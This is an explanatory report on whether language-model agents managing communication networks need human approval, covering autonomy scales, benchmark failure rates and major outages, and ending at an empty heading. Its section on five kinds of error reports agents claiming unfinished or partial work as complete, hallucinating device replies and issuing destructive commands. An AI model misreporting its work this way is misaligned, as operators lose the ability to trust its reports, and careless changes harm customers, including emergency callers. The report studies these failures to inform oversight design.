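# Human Review or Full Autonomy for Language Models That Manage Networks

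## What is the choice between a supervised and an autonomous model?

A communication network carries data between places using routers and switches that forward packets, base stations that reach phones by radio, the fibre that joins them, and the software that controls it all. Telephone companies, internet providers, cloud firms and universities run such networks. A large language model ("the model") is a program trained on text that responds to prompts with text, code or commands. Chatbots are the most familiar use. Models can now diagnose network faults, write device settings and apply them, and they answer customers of the companies that own the networks. They also produce falsehoods that read like facts, so anyone who uses a model in a network must decide whether a person checks its decisions before they take effect or the model acts by itself.

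### What running a network involves

The daily work of managing a network has four parts. Monitoring means gathering measurements and alarms from the devices. Diagnosis means using these to work out what has gone wrong and where. Configuration means changing device settings, for example to connect a new customer or move traffic off a busy link. Repair means restoring service after a fault, for example by changing a setting or sending a technician with a spare part.

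Staff do most of this from a network operations centre (NOC), a control room with a view of the whole network. AT&T opened an early one in New York in 1962 to watch its long-distance telephone system (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, 2026). The *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) from TM Forum, a telecoms trade association, counts every production task that needs no site visit as NOC work: analysis, prediction, choosing a remedy, dispatching technicians and remote operation.

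In practice, network management combines automated and manual work. *6G* (2026), an article on future mobile networks, describes automated functions alongside manual configuration, tickets (records used to pass a task from one person to the next) and people who respond to incidents. To show why operators want more automation, it uses the example of a dense national network with 100,000 to a million radio cells and an assumed figure of about a million configuration decisions a day, which nobody measured. That is nearly twelve a second, too many for any control room to approve one at a time.

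A configuration change edits the lines of text that control how a device behaves, and it can be very small. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) gives an example from ShowNet, a large demonstration network that engineers build each year for a trade fair near Tokyo. A switch was using only one of several routes to the same destination. An engineer asked a chatbot what was missing, and it correctly suggested two settings, one that allows up to 64 parallel paths and one that lets paths through different neighbouring networks count as equal.

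On modern equipment, an engineer can first prepare such an edit as a candidate configuration, a copy that has no effect on traffic, and then commit it to the live network. The engineer can also use a confirmed commit, which makes the device return to its old configuration unless somebody confirms the new one within a set time. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, treats both mechanisms as mature. Commit authority is the power to apply a change to the live network, and most of the argument about supervised and autonomous models is over who should hold it.

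### Models, agents and hallucinations

A language model on its own only produces text, which an engineer has to copy into a router by hand. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can read data and take actions over several steps. For example, it might query a router, read the reply, search old tickets, and then query another router. A proposal is something the agent has drafted but not applied, such as a diagnosis with a new configuration attached. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of the field, uses "agent" for a wide range of systems, up to a controller that continuously submits changes and verifies the results. Readers can therefore infer little about a system's authority from the word alone, since an agent may have a dozen tools and no right to change anything.

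The ShowNet chatbot was one of these restricted agents. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 105 engineers used it over two weeks in 2025. It could search the design documents, read tickets and run commands on routers and switches. Nakamura and Eguchi had disabled its ability to change configurations, because a faulty change could have disrupted the exhibition.

A hallucination is fluent, plausible output that is false or has no basis in the data at hand. A model builds its output piece by piece from patterns in the text it learned from, and a command that does not exist can fit those patterns as well as one that does. At ShowNet, a participant asked for any links on the core routers that ran the IS-IS routing protocol but did not have their maximum packet size (MTU) set to 9000. Answering this takes two steps, listing the interfaces that run IS-IS and then checking the MTU of each. The model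 combined them into one command, `show clns interface brief | include MTU`, which resembles a real Cisco command but was rejected as invalid by the Cisco routers.

Syntax errors caused 213 of the chatbot's 1,427 commands to fail. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the proportion matters less than the kinds of error. A rejected command causes a short delay, since the device catches the mistake. A worse error occurred when another participant asked for the tickets assigned to one organisation and got a list of entirely fictitious ones. The system did not flag the error, and Nakamura and Eguchi could not find the cause.

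A command that the device accepts but that does the wrong thing is even worse for a live network. In *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026) note that a recommendation with flawless syntax can still be unsafe because the model may rely on stale measurements, misread a local policy, affect the wrong services or ignore a maintenance window. The facts that would expose the mistake, such as an exception for one customer, may not be in any document the model can retrieve. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document without formal standing, but its list is a reasonable summary of what a syntax check misses.

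### One fault under three arrangements

Suppose an optical component on the link between two cities begins to fail at two in the morning. Packets go missing, and the routers at both ends and the services that use the link raise alarms. iTecSpec's *7.3.2 Generic autonomous network level*, a copy of part of a specification from the mobile standards body 3GPP, divides the response to such alarms into tasks: collect information about the fault, filter the alarms, recognise the fault, demarcate it (find where it lies), analyse the ways to recover, and evaluate and choose an action.

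Suppose an agent does all of this. It discards the secondary alarms, finds the failing link and proposes raising the link's routing cost so that traffic takes another path until a technician replaces the part. The diagnosis is right, but the agent's measurements of the other path are an hour old, and a customer's nightly backup has since filled it. Moving traffic there would cause congestion and affect more customers than the original fault.

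With a human in the loop, an action takes effect only after a person approves it. In the version that Cui and colleagues describe, software first checks that the configuration fits the device's data schema and that the agent has permission for that type of operation. An operator then sees the configuration together with a confidence score, the reasons behind it and a projection of what will happen if nobody acts. The operator approves, modifies, rejects or defers, and the system records the decision. Neither automatic check would notice that the path is full. The engineer on duty might notice by looking at a current traffic graph, in which case the flaw does no harm. Meanwhile, the faulty link keeps losing packets until the engineer gets to the proposal and reads it.

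With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. The agent reroutes the traffic as soon as it diagnoses the problem. This would have spared customers the wait for approval if the proposal had been sound, but the change causes congestion at once. The congestion lasts until the engineer notices the new alarms, connects them with the agent's change and orders a rollback to the last known good configuration.

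Under full autonomy, no person approves or watches each action. The agent applies the change, and only automatic checks can catch the error, such as a simulation beforehand or a monitor that triggers a rollback when packet loss rises. If these checks work, customers notice a short disturbance and the engineers read about it in a log the next morning. Otherwise, the congestion lasts until the backup ends or somebody complains.

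The agent did the same work in each case, with the same flaw. The arrangements differ in who holds commit authority. A human in the loop keeps it. A human on the loop gives it to the agent but keeps a veto, which is useful only if the person notices the problem in time and the action is reversible. Under full autonomy, the agent holds it outright, within limits that people set in advance.

Zhang and colleagues grade delegation separately from capability, on a scale from C0 to C4. At C0 people select and approve every substantive action, and at C1 the system proposes actions and a person approves them. At C2 the system handles routine work within fixed guardrails and escalates unusual, ambiguous or risky cases to a person. At C3 it acts over a broader scope without approval for each action, and at C4 it governs itself within a declared domain. They place Google's B4, a controller that spreads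 traffic over long-distance links according to explicit objectives, at about C2. They place an assistant that draws on logs and documents to draft changes at only C0 or C1, although it can interpret far more than B4. A narrow system can hold more authority than a versatile one because engineers can verify it within its domain.

C2 also shows that an operator can use both arrangements in one system. The same agent may restart a failed process on its own but wait for human approval before it changes a core router.

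### The ladder of autonomy levels

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out a ten-level scale of automation, ranging from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting while ignoring the person. For this report, the important border is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. The researchers also separated four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each of which could be automated to a different degree.

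TM Forum's scale for networks, the one telecoms companies usually mean when they announce a "level", has nearly the same four functions, which it calls awareness, analysis, decision and execution. It adds a fifth, intent, which means setting the goals. Its six levels are based on a more recent model, the levels of self-driving cars, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026). In TM Forum's 2024 version, responsibility passes from people to the system as follows.

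| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | people | people | people | people | people |
| 1 Assisted | shared | shared | people | people | people |
| 2 Partial autonomy | system | shared | shared | people | people |
| 3 Conditional autonomy | system | system | shared | shared | people |
| 4 High autonomy | system | system | system | system | shared |
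| 5 Full autonomy | system | system | system | system | system |

The "Decision" column is the most relevant to this choice. Up to Level 2, people make the decisions, even when the system carries them out. TM Forum calls the step from Level 3 to Level 4 a significant leap because machines assist with decisions under human oversight at Level 3 and make the decisions themselves at Level 4. A person still helps set the objective at Level 4.

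The autonomy levels are too coarse to show who approves what, because a task can be labelled "shared" without specifying how people and the system share it. iTecSpec's *5 Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces the definitions from 3GPP's parallel table, which state that this collaboration depends on the scenario and that the framework does not cover it. A Level 3 network might require a person to approve every change or only let a person watch, so two networks with the same rating can carry different risks.

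A level also applies to a scenario, meaning one kind of work in one part of the network, such as TM Forum's example of fault management in the radio access network. Level 4 covers "select scenarios", and only Level 5 covers all of them. A company can reach Level 4 in one scenario while its engineers do much of the other work by hand. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operator alliance NGMN, puts today's automation at Levels 2 and 3.

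Operators hope to gain mostly speed from greater autonomy. *Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version of TM Forum's autonomy scale and set a goal for each level, without measurements to support it: repairs within weeks at Level 0, then days, hours and minutes, then seconds at Level 4, and services that "never fail" at Level 5.

### Fast loops and slow loops

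How much speed matters depends on the job. Much of network management consists of control loops, cycles in which a system measures something, compares it with a goal and corrects it. *AI-native Interconnect Framework for Integration of Large Language Model Technologies* (Tarkoma, Morabito and Sauvola, 2023) describes a common pattern with four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that all draw on shared knowledge. A network runs many of these loops at once, and the slowest take at least a million times as long as the fastest.

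The fastest network decisions take milliseconds. In each time slot, which lasts a millisecond or less, a 5G base station decides which phone may use which piece of radio spectrum. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications for open radio networks, divides control by response time. Control that must respond in under ten milliseconds stays in the base station. Between ten milliseconds and one second, a nearby controller can handle tasks such as steering phones from a crowded cell to an emptier one. Above one second, a slower controller can set policies for the faster ones. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault or drafting a configuration change takes minutes, sometimes hours.

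Neither a person nor a large language model is quick enough for the fastest control loops. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light flashes, and much longer to read an alarm. If a model writes a hundred words a second, a twenty-word command takes it a fifth of a second, not counting the time to read data and reason about it. The base station goes through two hundred slots in that fifth of a second. The model's delay also varies from one answer to the next, whereas a fast loop needs a guaranteed response time. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave such control to deterministic controllers, optimisers and compact learned policies, whose timing and stability engineers can bound, and use language models for slower, supervisory work. Tarkoma and colleagues warned in 2023 that language models may not suit tasks that require real-time responses.

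Human review is difficult in control loops that last a few seconds, such as restarting a crashed function or shifting load between servers. A small model or a prepared script has time to act, but a person hardly has time to read a proposal. Someone "on the loop" can therefore only undo an action after it happens.

The choice between supervising a language model and letting it act autonomously arises mainly in loops of seconds to hours. A model can still influence faster loops. In one design that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model writes the objectives or constraints, and an established controller keeps the authority to execute. A wrong objective would then steer thousands of fast decisions toward the wrong result, even if each decision correctly followed the objective. Human review is therefore useful when the objective changes, because the controller's later decisions come too quickly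 for a person to check.

### The dilemma

*Large Language Model as a Catalyst* (Wang, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) tried both supervised and autonomous models on the choice of sites for new base stations, and describes a trade-off between efficiency and safety. A fully autonomous model is more efficient because it saves labour. But models hallucinate, and in automated network management a false output can create hazards and faults. Having a person verify and correct the output reduces the danger but makes the process less efficient. In customer service, for example, staff can review and adjust a model's answers so that users get accurate information, which slows the work but gives users more reason to trust the result.

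Wang and colleagues argue that the choice should be made task by task. That seems right, but their passage includes no estimates of the labour saved, the hazard or the lost efficiency, and the best choice for any given task depends on how large these are. They also assume that the person reviewing the output will notice what is wrong with it.

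## How often do language models get network decisions wrong?

The risk in that trade-off depends first on how often the model is wrong. In several tests published between December 2025 and October 2026, the strongest model's failure rate ranged from zero to about three-quarters of the tasks. The lowest rate comes from *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026), in which researchers asked three free chatbots to set up routing in an emulated network and used each chatbot's first answer unedited. OpenAI's ChatGPT gave fully working configurations, Google's Gemini came close, and Mistral's LeChat hallucinated and left routing tables incomplete. The highest rates come from tests in which a model had to repair faults in networks of up to hundreds of routers, or set up protocols whose steps depend on one another.

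The error rate depends on the task, the size of the network, the tools the model has, and whether the tester counts a nearly right answer as right, so there is no single rate to use when weighing human review against full autonomy.

### Repairing a broken network

Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) introduced Cornetto, a test of whether models can repair faulty configurations, in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*. Operators keep their real configurations secret, so the team generated working ones for real network maps of 20 to 754 nodes and then added faults. There are 27 kinds of fault, such as giving a router the wrong identity number for a neighbouring network, so that the two stop exchanging routes, or putting a blocking rule at the top of a traffic filter. The team placed each fault alone, and 50 combinations of two to eight faults, in a small, a medium and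 a large network, which makes 231 scenarios. The average scenario has about 16,000 lines of configuration, and the faults alter less than half a percent of them.

The model receives the map, the configuration files and an accurate list of symptoms, such as a router that cannot reach a certain range of addresses. It must name the faulty routers, explain the faults and write the corrected lines in a single answer, with no chance to test them first. Software called a network verifier then computes how traffic would flow under the corrected configuration and checks the result against every rule that the undamaged network satisfied. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) adds the difficulty of working from users' tickets, which are less dependable than an accurate list of symptoms.

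Suppose a fault breaks ten rules. One model's repair restores eight, leaves two broken and breaks two others. Its scores are calculated over the ten original rules plus the two newly broken ones, so its fix score is 8/12, or 67%, and its regression rate is 2/12, or 17%. A second model edits less. It restores five of the ten rules and breaks no others, so its fix score is 50% and its regression rate is zero. The first model is more effective, but the second is safer. Neither has fully repaired the network, which would require restoring all ten rules without breaking any others.

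Seven of the nine models repaired a meaningful share of the damage:

| Model | Released | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | November 2025 | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
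| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

The other two, Grok 4.1 Fast (November 2025) and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B (August 2025), repaired almost nothing. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest regression rate, 2.0%, so a low rate means little unless the model also makes repairs.

GPT-5.2 restored the most rules, but Claude 4.5 Opus broke rules at less than half the rate. Protogeros and colleagues describe Opus as more conservative in its repairs. A model that attempts more repairs will tend to restore more rules and have more chances to break others, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3 Pro repaired less than GPT-5.2 and broke more. Opus looks like the better candidate for an operator choosing which model may commit changes. It fully repaired nearly as many networks as GPT-5.2, and a partly repaired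 network needs an engineer anyway. For the average fault in Cornetto, which broke about 1,500 rules, even a regression rate of 8.6% means about 140 new violations.

Models performed worse as networks grew and as the number of faults rose. With more faults, the ones they named were still mostly real, but they missed more because they tended to stop after finding some. In some scenarios, a model identified the problem but wrote a poor correction. The stronger models nearly always did better with all the files than with only the faulty ones, so irrelevant text was not their main obstacle.

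Cornetto judges a model on a single untested answer, which is harsh because a sensible engineer would check a large repair before committing it. It has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many of the 231 networks an engineer could fix under the same conditions. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that a model should work in a loop with a verifier, proposing and correcting repairs until the network satisfies the rules.

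### Configuring routers with feedback

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets agents check their work. Its 480 tasks come from 96 templates based on vendor manuals, tutorials and lab exercises, each with five versions that use different addresses, interfaces and names. The agent works on emulated routers that run vendors' own software. It has 20 turns, and can read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostic commands, wait for the network to settle, or submit the task as finished. Hidden tests then examine how the network behaves.

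In one successful run, the agent used feedback from the network to fix an error before submitting. It had to set three routing policies on four routers. When it applied the third policy, the router accepted the command but silently replaced the first policy, because both used the same interface and direction. The agent noticed a wrong entry in a routing table, read the configuration, found the conflict and moved the third policy to a different router. It submitted a correct network on turn 19. If it had submitted as soon as the router accepted its commands, the first policy would have been missing.

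The team used two Qwen models from April 2025 and two DeepSeek models from April 2026. They tested each model with and without "thinking", a stretch of written reasoning before each action.

| Model | Thinking | Passed | Wrongly submitted | Submitted without trying | Ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 4.6% | 12.1% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 9.4% | 46.0% | 0% | 44.6% |
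| Qwen3-32B | off | 23.3% | 37.3% | 0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 42.1% | 40.0% | 1.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | off | 65.6% | 14.8% | 0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | on | 79.4% | 7.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | off | 85.2% | 3.3% | 0% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | on | 73.8% | 9.8% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because some runs reached the right configuration but hit the turn limit before the agent submitted it. This happened in about half of the runs where DeepSeek-V4-pro, with thinking off, hit the limit.

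That best setting also had an average test score of 0.961, well above its pass rate of 85.2%, because the average gives partial credit. A run that satisfies nine of its ten tests scores 0.9 but does not pass. The two figures imply that the failed runs satisfied about 74% of their tests on average. The pass rate matters more to an operator because a mostly correct configuration can still fail. For example, if an agent sets up two links to a neighbouring network but omits the rule that chooses between them, traffic may take the wrong link.

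Thinking helped three of the models and hurt the strongest. DeepSeek-V4-pro sometimes wrote several actions in one turn, although the interface allows only one. When it received an error message, it submitted the task without having configured anything. This error is little evidence about the model's knowledge of networks, and better software around the model might prevent it. It still matters, because an agent on a live network also has to use its tools correctly.

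Even the 85.2% may overstate the agent's performance. The hidden tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it, so Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass while leaking routes or cutting off something outside the task. Success on one version of a task was also weak evidence of success on another. Differences between versions of the same template typically accounted for more than half of the variation in scores, though some of this may be randomness in the model's output.

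*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) found much higher failure rates with a similar arrangement. Agents had up to 100 turns or 30 minutes on emulated routers. The test has only five tasks, from basic routing among four routers to a company network with two internet providers, and each model made 75 runs. GPT-5 (August 2025) failed in 76.0% of its runs, Qwen3-Coder-30b (July 2025) in 88.0%, Llama-3.3 (December 2024) in 93.3% and Qwen3-Coder-Next (February 2026) in 94.7%.

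GPT-5 completed the basic task in 60% of runs, the intermediate tasks in 13.3% and the expert tasks in 16.7%. The intermediate tasks used OSPF, a routing protocol in which addresses, areas and links between neighbours must be configured correctly and in order. An early mistake spoiled the later steps, and agents made things worse while trying to recover. Twabi and colleagues count a run as a "meltdown" if it shows any of five signs, such as repeating one command four times in a row, issuing three destructive commands in a span of five, or submitting with a very low score. GPT-5 had the best results but also the highest meltdown rate, 38.7%. Llama-3.3 had the lowest rate, largely because it gave up after fewer than four turns on average, which on a live network would often do less harm than a meltdown.

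Some of the rise from 24% to 85% is probably progress, since DeepSeek-V4-pro is eight months newer than GPT-5. But the models were run on different tests with different tasks, and five tasks are too few to give a reliable percentage.

How often an agent fails also depends on its tools. *ANI-Gamut* varied only the agent's interface, keeping the task, network and model the same. With a raw command shell, the agent failed in all six runs of a task that involved changing a live network. With an interface that accepted structured service requests, applied them, validated the result and rolled back failures, it succeeded in all six at roughly a tenth of the cost. Six runs with each interface is a small sample, but the contrast is hard to dismiss. No run damaged other customers' services, even with the raw shell. The researchers credit this to the test network, which isolates customers from one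 another, rather than to the agent's care.

### Finding the cause of a fault

A model doesn't need permission to change the network to diagnose a fault, but a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) presents NIKA, a collection of 640 emulated incidents covering 54 kinds of problem. The researchers tested three models on 150 of these incidents, running each one twice with the fault in a different place. GPT-5 detected that something was wrong in 89.0% of cases, located the fault in 68.7% and identified the root cause in 55.3%. The rates for the same three tasks were 74.0%, 36.0% and 22.0% for GPT-5 mini, and 19.0%, 5.5% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-20B.

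GPT-5 located 97% of link failures, which have direct symptoms, but only 58% of the problems in which traffic or software competed for resources. In those cases it had evidence of damaged packets and overflowing queues, but gave explanations like "link unstable" without looking for the cause of the instability. Locating faults and finding their causes also became harder as networks grew from about 11 nodes to about 100, while detection held steady.

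Very few of these errors came from malformed commands. Only 0.7% of GPT-5's tool calls failed, compared with 14.9% of commands that failed on syntax at ShowNet, the trade-fair network where engineers used a chatbot. NIKA's agents called well-documented tools, while the ShowNet chatbot had to write each device's commands from memory. Better tools can prevent most malformed commands, but the diagnosis can still be wrong in nearly half the cases.

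A specialised system may do much better than a general model with tools. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues report that BiAn, a system at Alibaba Cloud, located the faulty device with 95.5% accuracy across 357 incidents. But those incidents are not public, and finding the faulty device is easier than determining the cause.

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models in these larger tests, four released in 2026. It has 126 root-cause tasks and 108 tasks in which the agent reconstructs the path that traffic takes. The team, most of them at the equipment maker Huawei, built the tasks from real maintenance cases and recorded the devices' replies, which a program plays back to the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex agent, found the complete root cause in 47.6% of the root-cause tasks and the right path in 88.0% of the path tasks. Sonnet-5.5 scored 34.9%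 and 32.4%, Qwen3.7-Max 25.4% and 40.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 17.5% and 26.9%. The tasks differ too much from NIKA's to conclude that GPT-5.5 is worse than GPT-5, which scored higher there. Many CTBench tasks contain several faults, and the agent must name every affected device and component as well as the cause.

CTBench is also the only one of these tests with a human baseline. Five experts took 40 to 60 minutes per task and got 81.0% of the root causes and 96.3% of the paths right. The best agent gave a wrong diagnosis about 52% of the time, and even the experts did so about 19% of the time. The comparison may favour the experts somewhat, because the team discarded candidate tasks that its reviewers could not agree were solvable.

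The agent's disadvantage was largest when it had to reason from indirect evidence. On 19 tasks, GPT-5.5 was right 73.7% of the time when the obvious diagnostic command was available and 36.8% when it was not. It also skipped at least one check on the experts' list in 47 of the 60 root-cause tasks it solved. Yan and colleagues consider this a serious gap because an engineer needs the evidence before acting on a diagnosis. But they accept only one prescribed route to each answer, so their measure probably misses some sound reasoning.

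None of these larger tests includes a model released after August 2026. Current models probably make fewer errors, but how many fewer is unknown.

### What engineers thought of the answers

At ShowNet, Nakamura and Eguchi invited engineers to mark the chatbot's answers as helpful or faulty during real work rather than set tasks. The engineers marked 389 answers, less than a tenth of the total, and rated 68.1% of those helpful. The share was highest for requests to check the state of the network, at 77.0%, and much lower for troubleshooting, at 58.7%. The chatbot used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

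A positive mark also doesn't guarantee that an answer was correct. The engineers chose which answers to mark, and someone who doesn't notice an error may call the answer helpful. Only 43.8% of the marks from the vendors' own product specialists were positive, compared with 71.2% of those from the operations staff. Nakamura and Eguchi attribute this to a lack of briefing, which led the specialists to ask for things the chatbot could not do, and they give two examples. The specialists may also have noticed more errors because they knew the products best. They gave only 32 marks, too few to show which explanation is right.

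One participant asked the chatbot for basic configuration commands for a Cisco 8000 series router. The chatbot wrote commands for the IOS XE operating system, but that series runs IOS XR, which has a different command structure. The chatbot also often wrote faulty configurations for devices whose manuals are not public, presumably because its training data contained little or nothing about them.

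### Five kinds of error

The most dangerous errors are silent ones, which are wrong results that the model reports as finished and correct. Many hallucinations are silent, but some are immediately obvious, and some silent errors involve no hallucination. The failures in these tests fall into five overlapping kinds.

| Kind of error | Is it a hallucination? | Is it silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented commands or facts | Yes | Facts usually; commands seldom |
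| Altered task parameters | Yes | Usually |
| Missing knowledge | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Partial repair | Not in itself | Yes, if the model presents it as complete |
| False completion | Often | Always |

Devices reject most commands that a model invents, but no similar check catches invented facts. A ShowNet participant asked the chatbot for the names of certain staff members, which weren't in its documents. The chatbot gave entirely wrong names, and only someone who knew the staff could have noticed.

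Altered parameters are harder to spot because the work looks competent. In one NetConfArena task, the agent had to build a virtual private network using addresses that began with 192.168, but it replaced them with its own scheme that began with 10. The new addresses formed a reasonable configuration and every command was valid, but the result was wrong for that network. This counts as a hallucination because the new addresses had no basis in the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that models fall back on familiar patterns from their training data.

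Missing knowledge can lead a model to hallucinate or to use a real method that doesn't suit the task. At ShowNet, the chatbot hallucinated when it filled a gap in its knowledge with a false assumption about the operating system. In another NetConfArena run, the agent had to combine several routes into one under the routing protocol RIP. It used a workaround from other protocols instead of RIP's own command for this. The commands it used were real, but they did not produce the combined route, and they disturbed other settings that the task required. A device exposes the first kind of error if it rejects the commands, but the second kind shows up only in how the network behaves.

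A model can make a partial repair without saying anything false. In Cornetto, when there were several faults to find, models often described real ones, fixed some of them and left the rest. Partial repairs also include those that restore one service but break another. A partial repair can go unnoticed for longer than a failed one because an engineer who sees the original alarm disappear has reason to believe the work is done.

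False completion, in which an agent reports unfinished work as done, hides any other error it made. In some NetConfArena runs, the agent wrote several actions at once and hallucinated replies from devices that had never answered. In others, it gave up and submitted the task anyway. The person or program receiving the task gets the same report in both cases.

This makes the pass rate a poor guide to how far an operator can rely on an agent that works alone. When an agent runs out of turns, the failure is visible and somebody can take over, so the share of its submissions that are wrong matters more. For DeepSeek-V4-pro, that share works out to about one in 23 with thinking off. With thinking on, it was one in five, counting the tasks the model submitted without trying. For Qwen3-8B, thinking doubled the pass rate, from 4.6% to 9.4%, but nearly quadrupled the number of wrong submissions, so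 that more than four in five of the tasks it reported as finished were not.

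## What can one wrong change do to a live network?

A wrong change submitted by an agent can disconnect one office or cut off phone service across a whole country. The damage depends on the change's blast radius, which is the number of devices, services or customers it can affect if it is wrong, and on its reversibility, which is how quickly and completely the operator can undo it. The damage also grows the longer the fault goes unnoticed, and further still if the fault cuts off the engineers who have to repair it.

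A rough estimate of the expected harm from a change is

p × (1 − c) × N × T

where p is the probability that the change is wrong, c is the catch rate (the share of wrong changes that a reviewer or an automatic check stops), N is the number of customers who lose service and T is how many hours they lose it for. T covers everything from the change to the return of service, including the hours that engineers spend looking for the cause. The formula ignores what the customers were trying to do, and an hour without video is less serious than an hour without emergency calls.

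Tests of language models measure p, but N and T vary far more from one change to another. Suppose an agent wrongly restarts a base station and 500 phones lose service for six minutes, a total of 50 device-hours. When AT&T's mobile network failed in February 2024, more than 125 million devices lost service and the company needed nearly two hours just to undo the change, or roughly 250 million device-hours. The agent would have to repeat its mistake about five million times to do as much damage.

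People and conventional automation caused that outage, as well as those at Rogers in 2022, Optus in 2025 and Facebook in 2021. These outages give a baseline for the damage a wrong change can do, whoever makes it. Because they are famous for their size, they don't show how often people make such errors and can't be compared with models' failure rates.

### A rollback that did not end the outage

According to the US communications regulator's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (FCC, 2024), one AT&T employee misconfigured a new piece of network equipment and another put it into service at 2:42 a.m. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration first, but nobody did, and laboratory tests had not revealed the error. Other equipment passed the error on until a safety mechanism called protect mode cut the connections to stop it from spreading.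 Three minutes after the change, AT&T's customers had lost voice and 5G data service across the country.

More than 25,000 calls to 911, the US emergency number, failed. A phone that cannot register with its own network can usually still reach 911 through any tower in range, but phones attached to AT&T's towers could not because the voice service behind the towers was down.

AT&T removed the faulty equipment in about two hours but took at least twelve to restore full service. Once protect mode ended, millions of phones tried to register at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. Some 911 calls were still failing that afternoon. A rollback restores devices' old settings but does not reconnect the customers who dropped off. An agent's ability to restore a configuration in seconds therefore only partly protects against a change that disconnects everyone simultaneously.

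The FCC also found that proper controls on the next piece of equipment would have prevented the outage despite the misconfiguration. Within 48 hours, AT&T began scanning its network for equipment that lacked those controls and adding them. It also changed its procedures so that maintenance cannot start until somebody confirms that the required review has happened. Previously, it had relied on employees to follow the rule. A later FCC notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), lists the industry practices that could have prevented or limited the outage. These practices, all of which had existed for almost a decade or longer, include testing changes in a laboratory that resembles the live network and writing a plan for reversing them.

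### Thirteen hours unnoticed

AT&T's failure was hard to miss because it disconnected everyone. A much smaller fault at Optus, an Australian operator, lasted longer because nobody recognised it. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, its contractor Nokia locked a gateway to prepare for a firewall upgrade before anyone had diverted the traffic that used it. Ordinary calls soon switched to another gateway, but most calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not.

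TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, republished a detailed account of the independent review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott. Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 84 got through by another route within Optus, 66 got through on rival networks, and 455 never connected. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) linked two deaths to unconnected calls.

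The first alert came minutes after the work began, and Nokia dismissed it as a side effect of the planned change. After a second alert, Optus asked whether the firewall work was responsible but did not investigate. Checks after the change showed the rate of failed calls rising, but the engineers missed this too. Optus's chief executive later said that the telemetry had shown nothing abnormal and that the company did not specifically monitor emergency calls, as iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reported. Schott found that Optus had monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid failures in a few states.

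Five customers phoned Optus to report that they could not reach Triple Zero. The call-centre staff were following a script about immediate danger and did not pass on any of the reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service raised the problem at 1:31 pm. At 2:20 pm Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and calls worked again within minutes.

The change was easy to reverse all along, and anyone who acted on the first alert could have ended the outage within the hour. A person on the loop would have had the same difficulty as Optus's staff, and an automatic monitor that tracked only the national total would have done no better.

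The Optus outage also shows that a count of customers can be a poor measure of harm. It blocked 455 calls, far fewer than the more than 92 million blocked in AT&T's outage, but those 455 were all emergency calls. A later failure at Telstra, another Australian operator, gives some idea of how often a blocked emergency call leaves a person in need of help. It stopped more than 600 calls to Triple Zero, according to The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week*. Telstra then made 639 welfare checks and found seven callers who needed help, or about one in 90. ACMA (2026), the Australian regulator, has taken Optus's mobile business to court over the September outage.

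### Engineers cut off from their own network

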